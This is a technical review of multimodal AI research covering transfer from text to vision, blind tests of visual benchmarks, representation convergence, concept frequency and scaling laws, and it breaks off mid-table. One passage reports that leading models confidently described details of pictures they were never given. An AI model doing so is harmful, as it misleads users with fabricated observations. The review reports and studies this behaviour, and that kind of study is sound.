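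Han and colleagues next trained 16 models, each with 3 billion parameters, on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as law, biology or food. The best models on the Vision-Centric tests all scored above 42%. Some of these were trained on texts about visible things, such as art or food, but others were trained only on code, mathematics or academic papers. A language model that labelled the training text found descriptions of visible things in only 3.7% of code passages, compared with 26.9% of web passages. Han and colleagues suggest that models learn general skills in logic and composition from code and mathematics, and can apply them to pictures as well as programs.

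They also varied the share of each kind of text, and visual scores kept improving until reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) made up about 75% of the total. A small amount of text about the visible world was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best of 30 mixtures tested had 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, and scored 32.7% on average. With reasoning text still at 60%, cutting visual description to 5% gave 31.9%, and raising it to 30% gave 31.6%.

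Every run used 30 billion tokens in total, so more visual description meant less of other text. The result therefore shows how to divide a fixed amount of training text, and a model trained on more text of every kind might still benefit from further descriptions. Results across the whole search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and every run used the same random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

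### Perception and reasoning

Han and colleagues conclude that training on text gives a model two separate head starts with images, one in reasoning about them and one in perceiving them. The head start in perception seems to come from varied text rather than any particular subject. The model trained on web pages did best on the General tests and on reading text and charts. It was also best at detecting whether an object was in a picture, especially when the object was small.

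Perception and reasoning also respond differently to the visual training. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, which learned from images without captions. With all three encoders, more reasoning text raised scores on reasoning-heavy tests, but scores on perception tests followed a different pattern with each encoder. Removing perception examples from the visual training lowered the General and text-and-chart scores most, while removing reasoning examples had modest effects. That comparison is uneven, however, because the training included 1.8 million perception examples and only 0.6 million reasoning examples.

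Models with better reasoning scores still gave mostly unsound explanations for their answers. Han and colleagues used another language model to judge the explanations. It rated 4.5% of them sound for models trained without code-reasoning text and 9.5% for models trained only on such text, whose explanations were six times as long.

For a larger test, they trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, with about 33% reasoning text, and the other used a mixture with 52%. The table gives their visual scores in percent, along with scores for versions that first practised on the visual questions with the images removed.

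| Text training | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-Centric | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% reasoning | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| 33% reasoning, with practice without images | 48.2 | 30.3 | 20.8 | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| 52% reasoning | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |
| 52% reasoning, with practice without images | 50.9 | 31.3 | 22.6 | 47.3 | 39.6 |

Contrary to the theory, the extra reasoning text helped more with tasks that are supposed to depend on perception than with reasoning-heavy ones. The General score rose by 2.7 points and the text and charts score by 2.1, while the two reasoning-heavy groups gained only 0.7 and 0.3. The second model also predicted ordinary text better, so it may have been a better language model overall. The evidence that text training improves later vision is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gives separate head starts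 in perception and reasoning.

### Answering without the image

Practice without images raised both models' overall scores by about 0.9 points. Knowledge scores rose by about two points, while scores for reading text and charts fell. Part of the benefit may come from learning the question format, but Han and colleagues think the models also got better at working out answers from the wording. They advise against making this method standard because it encourages a model to invent images it never received.

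A *blind test* measures how well such guessing works by giving a model the questions without the pictures. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can succeed. It may already know enough to answer, as when it uses the typical height of refrigerators to estimate the height of the one in the photograph. Without images, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems. A model may also exploit patterns in the test itself. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

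To measure the second kind, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had covered every question. The model's score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations. It hardly changed on MMMU, so success there without the images comes mostly from knowledge.

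This complicates Han and colleagues' results. Their Knowledge group includes MMMU and AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D. Three of the five Vision-Centric tests come from CV-Bench. Some of the apparent visual benefit of training on code and mathematics could therefore come from better guessing based on the question. Testing each model with and without the images would separate the visual benefit from better guessing.

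The problem also affects much stronger models. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. Leading models also seldom objected when an image was missing, and they confidently described visual details of nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

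The 70–80% figure makes the models seem to rely less on images than they do, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without images and 76% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. But random guessing among four options would get 25% right. Above that baseline, GPT-5.1 scored 23 points without images and 51 with them, so it kept 45%.

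Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1 still scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, which is good evidence that it uses the images. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, its score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter may explain part of that fall, since it keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Still, MicroVQA offers little evidence that GPT-5.1 can interpret microscope images.

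Visual tests can include questions that require looking. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) contains 522 visual tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed only four tasks on all three attempts. Models can still guess many of the answers in other new tests. On the 960 questions of *HumanVQA* (2026), they scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it. A rise in an older benchmark score may therefore reflect better language skills, better vision or both, and a learning curve drawn through such scores mixes the two.

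### Do text and image models converge?

A language model's knowledge of the world does not by itself explain why a simple projector can connect it to an image encoder. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the two networks already represent the world in similar ways. Under this hypothesis, as models grow and train on more varied data, their internal vectors converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. If so, the projector would only have to translate between two similar representations.

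Their argument starts with an idealized world of separate events, each of which appears as exactly one picture and one phrase. Consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under suitable conditions, training gives it vectors whose similarity is

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Since every picture has exactly one matching phrase, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for phrases, and so are the similarities. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours. An arrangement based on which colours appear together in photographs was roughly the same as one based on which colour words appear together in text, and it resembled human colour perception.

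Real pictures and phrases don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues themselves give. How far the idealized argument applies to real data therefore has to be measured.

Their measure compares neighbours. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and, for each image, found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model. The score for item i is

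sᵢ = |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

where Vᵢ and Tᵢ are the two sets of neighbours and k is ten. If three of the ten neighbours are the same, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with vision models, but the average reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

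In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size inflates many similarity measures. Longer vectors look more alike by chance, and deeper models have more layers to compare, of which researchers usually report only the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairs of images and captions, recomputed the scores and counted only similarity above this chance level. For a common measure of overall structure, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on which items are nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The representations of better models thus matched more closely in which items are near each other, but there was little sign that they matched in the distances between items.

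Even the agreement about neighbours may be shallow. In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The vision model could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make. Their agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. Agreement between text and images held steady only when the comparison covered the nearest 1% of the collection, which meant 150,000 neighbours in the largest case. The paper concludes that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. In the original small collection, it also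 found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes part of that last result to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement between text and image models also rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. However, these tests again used 1,024 images, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail. The upward trend is also uncertain. Some language models represent different captions of the same scene more consistently than others do, and *Platonic Representations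 under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of scale.

The encoder and the language model share broad categories, which may be enough to explain why so few examples suffice. The projector can quickly learn to place pictures of dogs near what the language model knows about dogs. The two networks disagree on finer distinctions, so those would have to come from the encoder and the visual training, roughly as Han and colleagues found for perception. Huh and colleagues compare this to people born blind who later gain sight. They expect such people to be unable to recognize shapes by eye at first, but to connect them quickly with what they know by touch, and studies of children who gained sight support this.

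Images still add to what a model learns from text. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), models pretrained on both text and visual data answered visual questions better than models pretrained on text alone, even after both had trained on such questions. Starting with text does not always help, either. Extra text barely lowers a model's loss on image captions, and audio models trained from scratch can beat those that began as text models.

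## Recognition accuracy and the number of examples

Image recognition was an early test of the logarithmic rule. By 2017, computing power and network size had been growing for years, but researchers still trained most vision systems on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) used a Google collection about 300 times as large to measure the effect of training on more pictures.

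### From 10 million pictures to 300 million

The collection, JFT-300M, had 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them were wrong. It sometimes labelled tortoise-shell glasses as tortoises. The collection had two million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and on the full collection of 300 million, making four passes over the data each time. They then used smaller, cleaner datasets to adapt each network to two harder tasks. Object detection requires drawing a box around every object and naming it correctly, and segmentation requires assigning a class to every pixel. On both tasks, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of pictures. On COCO, a detection test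 with a maximum score of 100, ten times the data raised the score by 4.9 points, from 31.9 with 30 million pictures to 36.8 with 300 million.

The extra categories contributed little to this gain. A network trained on 30 million pictures from only about 1,000 categories scored 31.2, close to the 31.9 it reached with all 18,291. Longer training contributed more. Four passes over ten times as many pictures take ten times as many training steps, and the largest run's score rose from 35.0 to 36.8 between 1.3 and 4 passes, when it was training only on pictures it had already seen. Network size also mattered, since training on the full collection instead of ImageNet added about 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. Sun and colleagues suspect that small networks were one reason an earlier study had found no further gains at 100 million Flickr photos.

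The experiment could not establish the exact shape of the curve because it compared only four amounts of data over a thirtyfold range. If the shortfall from 100 followed a power law through the scores at 30 and 300 million examples, the predicted score at 10 million would be only 0.13 points below the logarithmic line.

### Counting examples of each concept

CLIP can sort pictures into categories by comparing each picture with the category names, without a labelled training set for those categories. Researchers call this "zero-shot" recognition, a term that suggests the categories are new to the model. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) checked how often the categories had already appeared in the model's training data.

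The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, including goldfish, abbeys and brushing teeth. To find the captions that mentioned a concept, they reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and indexed them. They then used an image-tagging network called RAM++ to identify the pictures that showed the concept. They counted a training pair only if both its caption and its picture matched. Checking both was useful because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

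Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts in five public datasets, the largest of which had about 400 million image-text pairs. They tested 10 CLIP-style models and 24 image generators trained on these datasets. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of four of the CLIP-style models on concepts with different numbers of training examples.

| Model and training data | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
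|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| ViT-B-16, 12 million pairs | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B-32, 400 million pairs | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| ViT-L-14, 400 million pairs | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Accuracy rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples, a pattern the study calls log-linear. The pattern also held when the researchers counted only captions or only pictures, and when the task was to match images with captions. To test image generators, they asked six people to compare Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 named people with reference photographs. The likeness improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of times a name appeared in the training captions.

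The line isn't perfectly straight. For ViT-B-32, successive tenfold increases in the number of examples raised accuracy by 4.1, 5.4 and 9.0 points, so the gains were growing, as they do in the lower half of an S-shaped curve. For some of the smaller models, accuracy dipped on concepts with more than 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of these very common words are ambiguous, such as "watch" and "bear", or cover too wide a variety of pictures.

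The results for concepts with no counted examples don't fit the paper's title well. Both models trained on 400 million pairs recognized these concepts slightly better than concepts with one to ten examples. The count may have missed some examples, because RAM++ was set to avoid false matches even if it overlooked real ones. Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main graphs for this reason. But the models may also recognize some things from related concepts, and the count isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

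### Is frequency really the cause?

Models might recognize common concepts well only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test data from a training set of 200 million pairs. A model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

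They also found the log-linear pattern in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions. Its mix of concepts differs from the web's, so a concept that is rare online isn't necessarily rare in this set.

This weakens another objection, that rare concepts are harder to recognize, but doesn't eliminate it. Many of the rare concepts are bird species and aircraft models, which differ from similar ones in small details. The study compares different concepts within one model. It didn't add pictures of one bird species and measure how much better the model became at recognizing it, which would test more directly how much examples help.

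### What a rare concept costs

For ViT-B-32, accuracy rose by 18.6 points over three tenfold steps in the number of examples, or 6.2 points per step. If the relation does hold for adding examples, a concept with 100 training examples would need 100,000 to gain 18.6 points.

A developer who collected more of the web, with concepts in the same proportions, would have to enlarge the whole dataset from 400 million pairs to 400 billion. Searching for this concept alone would require 99,900 more pairs, an increase of 0.025%. Doing the same for 290 rare concepts would take 29 million pairs, or about 7% more data. The "exponential" data requirement in the paper's title therefore comes mainly from collecting data indiscriminately. However, a targeted search requires someone to know in advance which concepts the model will need, and the web may not have 100,000 pictures of each.

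Better models can also compensate for having fewer examples. ViT-L-14 scored about 12 points higher than ViT-B-32 in every group with at least one example, although both were trained on the same 400 million pairs. Since each tenfold increase in examples adds 6.2 points, matching that gain would take nearly a hundred times as many examples of every concept.

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built Let It Wag!, a set of 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts with a median of about 98 training examples. The CLIP encoder used in LLaVA scored 75.5% on ImageNet but only 45.3% on Let It Wag!, a gap of about 30 points. The best of the 40 models they tried scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on Let It Wag!, a gap of less than 12 points.

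### When the error follows a power law

Studies that plot overall error across many models usually report a power law. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP-style models on up to two billion image-text pairs. They increased model size, data and length of training together, and summarized all three as training compute. Error on ImageNet fell as compute to the power −0.11, so ten times the compute cut the error by about 22%. For OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on different data, the exponent was −0.16, so the same increase cut the error by about 31%.

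With an exponent of −0.11, a 40% error rate would fall to 31.0%, 24.1% and 18.7% over three tenfold increases in the number of examples. Accuracy would rise by 9.0, 6.9 and 5.4 points. A logarithmic curve would add 9.0 points each time, so after three increases it would predict an accuracy more than 5 points higher.

They also concern different comparisons, so both can be true. Udandarao and colleagues compared concepts within a model, while Cherti and colleagues compared whole models. Suppose that a model's accuracy on a concept with f training examples is

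accuracy = min(M, a + b · log₁₀ f)

where M is a ceiling. If the dataset grows tenfold in the same proportions, accuracy rises by b points on each concept that is still well below the ceiling, and not at all on those that have reached it. The average gain is then roughly b times the share of concepts below the ceiling. It starts at b and shrinks as more of the common concepts reach M, so a logarithmic rule for each concept produces a flattening curve for the average.

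The largest experiment on the number of examples shows both patterns. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image–text pairs. Sun and colleagues gave larger datasets more training, but here every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, with repeats where necessary. The table shows error rates in percent for the largest model.

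| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Pet breeds | 10.3 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Bird species | 41.6 | 39.1 | 36.3 |
| Where a household photo was taken | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

On ImageNet, the first tenfold increase in data cut error by 4.0 points and the second by only 0.7. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes around the world, the gains were 5.5 and 5.4 points, almost exactly what a logarithmic law would produce. Errors on bird species also fell steadily. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued gains on cultural tests to rare concepts, which only the largest dataset contains in useful numbers. Three dataset sizes are too few to show how long this trend will continue, and not every cultural test improved steadily.

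Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used a formula that allows for flattening at both ends:

error = A · (C + B)^(−α) + E

Here C is compute, B keeps the curve flat at small scales, where the model is little better than guessing, and E is the floor. They fitted the same form to the number of pairs processed. Accuracy under this formula is roughly S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of C, so a logarithmic line can fit the middle well.

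Nezhurina and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained on at most three billion pairs, counting repeats, and used it to predict the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion. They predicted 79.6% (95% interval 78.8% to 80.4%) and measured 79.2%. For MaMMUT, a related model that also learns to write captions, they predicted 82.0% and measured 80.3%, which was outside the interval. The formula assumes mostly fresh examples, but this run repeated the same 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. They attribute the shortfall to this repetition, so the curve depends on whether the examples are new as well as on how many there are.

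### Choosing the examples

Filtering can improve recognition of rare concepts more than adding data does. In Udandarao and colleagues' results, the ViT-B-16 architecture scored 39.1% on Let It Wag! after training on 400 million pairs from a web collection called LAION, and 44.2% with about 2.3 billion. It scored 52.9% with only 1.4 billion pairs from DataComp, a more carefully filtered collection. The comparison is rough because the training runs may have differed in other ways, but the number of pairs clearly doesn't determine the score by itself.

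Different filters remove different data. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to select five billion English pairs from their raw data. Training on these pairs instead of an unfiltered English sample of the same size improved results on tests such as ImageNet but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. The concepts in Let It Wag! come from standard benchmarks, so a higher score on it doesn't guarantee better recognition of things those benchmarks omit.

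Rebalancing the data, as in the example above, is more direct. Seven languages, including Telugu and Swahili, together made up only 0.8% of Wang and colleagues' data. Raising each one's share to 1% significantly improved the matching of images with captions in those languages, but slightly worsened it in the more common ones.

Synthetic data is another way to supply missing examples, but the results with SynthCI-30M were not promising. A ViT-B-16 model trained on its 30 million synthetic pairs scored 9.2% on Let It Wag!, while the same architecture trained on 12 million real pairs scored 11.5%. This is weak evidence about newer image generators, which might draw rare objects more accurately.

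*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the separate frequencies of two objects in the pretraining data also predict how well CLIP handles them together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found an advantage for familiar pairings. On synthetic pictures of paired concepts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the logarithm of how much more often the concepts occur together than chance would predict. A model may therefore do worse on an unusual combination of two objects even if it has seen plenty of examples of each.

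### Does the relation hold for current models?

Outside researchers can't repeat Udandarao and colleagues' count for the leading commercial models, because the developers don't publish the training data. The evidence for these models is indirect, and it suggests that frequency still affects accuracy but can't show whether the relation is still logarithmic.

In chat models, the language model must also name what the encoder detects. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that GPT-4V, LLaVA and similar models were much worse than CLIP at naming ImageNet categories, even though many of them use CLIP as their encoder. The models contained the necessary information but could use it reliably only for categories that were common in their own visual training. With enough such training, they matched the best classifiers.

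*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that models recognized emotions more accurately when the words for them were more common in text, in both English and Chinese. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on about a million questions on subjects such as birds, cars and aircraft. They found that models knew some categories better than others, and attributed this partly to the coverage of the training data and partly to weak connections between visual details and category names.

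*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao et al., January 2026) tested whether models could name 3,500 things, ranging from famous landmarks to obscure species and crafts. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro, got 47.4% right. It scored 59.4 on sports but 45.1 on nature, where models often gave general answers such as "flower". Zhou and colleagues think sports and brands are overrepresented on the web, but they didn't count examples. The overall score is also partly low by design, because they removed every question that all five of their trial models could answer, along with some other easy ones.

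Such errors also have causes other than a shortage of examples. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reasoning models with roughly 9 to 30 billion parameters on questions about people, places and objects in pictures. Misidentifying the subject caused 76.3% of the wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so they usually had the necessary facts and had failed only to identify the subject.

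Models sometimes fail to identify subjects they have learned to recognize. Min and colleagues selected pictures that a model identified correctly in some attempts but not in others, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning on a failed attempt. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 points. A telling detail, such as the keys that mark a painted figure as Saint Peter, raised it by 13.3 points. The model had learned enough from its training examples to recognize these subjects but didn't always notice the detail it needed to identify them. When Min and colleagues trained two smaller models to look for such details, the models' recognition accuracy rose by about two points on average, although the training was not designed to teach them new subjects.

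## How prediction error falls with compute in text, images and sound

The next token in any text, image or recording is itself the correct answer, so researchers can measure loss without the labelled pictures a recognition test needs, and can draw the same kind of curve for very different data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) for images, video, mathematical problems, and images paired with text. In all four, the loss followed a power law plus a constant as model size and compute grew. The best model size for a given amount of compute also followed a power law, with nearly the same exponent for each type of data. Later studies have confirmed the shape of the loss curve, but they disagree about the best model size.

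### The best model for a fixed budget

Most of these studies use the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which adds penalties for limited size and limited data to the floor. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*, fitted the formula to 64 audio models, which they trained in preparation for a larger family named SODA:

L = 3.169 + 215,886/N^0.684 + 4,750/D^0.439

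Suppose a developer can afford 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the largest budget in that experiment. Under the 6ND rule, doubling the model then means halving the number of tokens. The formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 200 billion | 0.389 | 0.052 | 3.610 |
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 0.151 | 0.095 | 3.415 |
| 2 billion | 25 billion | 0.094 | 0.129 | 3.392 |
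| 4 billion | 12.5 billion | 0.058 | 0.175 | 3.403 |
| 8 billion | 6.25 billion | 0.036 | 0.238 | 3.443 |

Loss is lowest at about 2.2 billion parameters. The smallest model has more data than it can use, while the largest has too little.

Researchers can also find this minimum without the formula. They choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one. For each budget, they fit a parabola to the losses against the logarithm of model size and take its lowest point as the best size. They then plot the best sizes against the budgets on logarithmic axes, and the slope of the line is the exponent. Manakul and colleagues did this for seven budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At about the budget in the table, this method gives a best size nearer 1.7 billion parameters.

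According to the formula, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)), so more of any extra compute should go towards reducing whichever penalty shrinks more slowly. In SODA's case that is the data penalty, and data should grow as C^0.61. The parabolas gave exponents of 0.58 for data and 0.37 for model size. These should add up to 1, because compute is proportional to model size times data. They add up to 0.95, and the difference gives some idea of the measurement error.

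### How fast the loss falls

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch on a mixture of text and images, with up to about 4 billion parameters. The lowest loss at each level of compute, C, fell in proportion to C^−0.049, close to the published C^−0.048 for GPT-3, OpenAI's text model from 2020. Models with a separate image encoder had the same exponent as those without one, and mixture-of-experts models had an exponent of −0.047. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 10–11% in each case, so adding images seems to have made almost no difference to how fast loss falls with compute.

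These exponents describe the total loss, including the floor. Shukor and colleagues got theirs by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute. They also fitted the full formula to the same models, which gave a floor of 1.904, an α of 0.301 and a β of 0.335. The exponent for the reducible loss is αβ/(α+β), or 0.158, which is more than three times their exponent for the total loss and means that ten times the compute removes 31% of the reducible loss.

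The two exponents are compatible because most of the loss cannot be reduced. At 10²¹ operations, the straight-line fit gives a loss of about 2.74, of which 0.84, or 30.5%, is reducible. If only that part shrinks, with an exponent of 0.158, the total loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.305 × 0.158, or 0.048, which is almost exactly the measured slope.

But the slope must flatten, because the reducible share of the loss keeps shrinking. Extended to 10²⁵ operations, the line without a floor predicts a loss of 1.74, which is below the floor estimated from the same models. The version with a floor predicts about 2.10. When Shukor and colleagues refitted the formula to random resamples of their models, the floor varied by about 0.34, so neither forecast is reliable at that scale.

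Ignoring the floor can also make loss seem to fall faster for one kind of data than another. Shukor and colleagues report that loss on image captions fell faster than loss on plain text, with exponents of 0.061 and 0.042. But once the floor is subtracted, their values of α and β give nearly equal exponents, 0.162 for captions and 0.161 for text. The captions had a lower floor, 1.57 compared with 2.22, so a larger share of their loss could still fall.

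Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, compared text, images and sound within one family of models. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters on up to 150 billion tokens. Their formula adds terms for interference between modalities and for repeated data, but it reduces to Chinchilla's when a model trains on one modality with no repeated data. The last two columns below are calculated from their exponents, assuming the best split of compute between model size and data.

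| Modality | Floor | α | β | Exponent for compute | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.91 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 32% |
| Images | 5.67 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Sound | 4.36 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 37% |

For images, αβ/(α+β) is 0.255/1.01, or 0.252, and 10^−0.252 is 0.56, so ten times the compute removes 44% of the reducible loss. The paper's more detailed results put α for images at 0.568, which would raise the reduction to 46%.

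With exponents this large, a logarithmic curve fits poorly, because each tenfold increase in compute brings a gain 32% to 44% smaller than the one before. A logarithmic line with the same initial slope would reach the floor once compute had grown about 360-fold for text, 160-fold for sound and 50-fold for images.

The ranking of the three modalities is less certain. Even for text, other studies that include a floor give very different rates. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of 0.098, which means that the loss above the floor falls by 20% for ten times the compute. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.198, which means a 37% fall. This range is wider than the gap between text and images in Khandelwal and colleagues' results. Part of the problem is that the floor and the exponent are hard to estimate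 separately. A fit with a lower floor leaves more loss above it, so the same measurements imply a smaller exponent.

For sound, SODA's formula implies a 46% reduction, compared with Khandelwal and colleagues' 37%, but it overestimated the losses of all four SODA models that Manakul and colleagues later trained to test it. Those models used up to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 40 times the most used to fit the formula, and the two largest had losses below the minimum it allows for their compute. Manakul and colleagues suggest that the true floor may be lower than 3.169 or that the exponents improve with scale.

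Khandelwal and colleagues' law did better on three training runs that they had kept out of the fit, predicting eight of nine losses to within 2.6%. But an error looks small as a percentage of the total loss when most of that loss is irreducible. For the text loss of a 12.6-billion-parameter model, the law predicted 2.487 and the measured value was 2.426. That error is 2.5% of the total loss but 12% of the reducible loss.

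### Why losses can't be compared across modalities

The floors of 5.67 for images and 1.91 for text are averages per token. Image and text tokens have little in common, so the higher floor doesn't mean that models are three times worse at images. A text token is often a whole word, and grammar and meaning narrow down what can come next. An image token might encode a small area of grass, where many slightly different textures would be equally plausible. A model can't predict which one the photograph contained, and the floor includes this uncertainty.

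For sound, the loss floor depends heavily on the tokenizer, the program that turns data into tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues used 40 audio tokens per second and found a floor of 4.36 per token, while Manakul and colleagues used 100 per second and found 3.17. Multiplying each floor by its token rate gives about 174 and 317 per second of sound, which reverses their order. Even these numbers aren't properly comparable, because the two tokenizers discard different details of the recording and both losses include some text tokens.

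Some models, such as those in *Beyond Language Modeling*, learn images by diffusion, with a loss that isn't based on probabilities. The training program mixes an image's encoder output with random noise, and the model predicts the difference between the clean output and the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, so it doesn't share a unit with the logarithmic loss on text.

In other studies, the "multimodal" loss covers only the text that accompanies images. Wu and colleagues measured how much the images reduce this loss by training pairs of models on identical text and replacing every image with blank tokens for one model in each pair. Without images, the loss was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. The images helped more as compute grew, but most of the loss still measured how well the models predicted language.

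A small drop in loss near the floor can also matter more than it seems to. Henighan and colleagues retrained their image-generating models to classify pictures. Classification errors kept falling as the models got larger, even where the loss on generating images had levelled off.

### More parameters or more data?

If the best split of compute between model size and data were the same for every modality, a developer could plan a multimodal model as if it were a text model. Shukor and colleagues found nearly the same split for plain text and captions, with data growing as about C^0.48 for both, where C is compute. *Beyond Language Modeling* reports that data should grow faster for images (C^0.63) than for language (C^0.53). Khandelwal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 for both. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the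 group behind *More Than Seeing*, found that model size should grow much faster than data for both.

The table gives the exponent for data in each study. "Dense" models use all their parameters for every token. The "images" column includes studies that count only the text accompanying images.

| Study | Type of model | Text | Images | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
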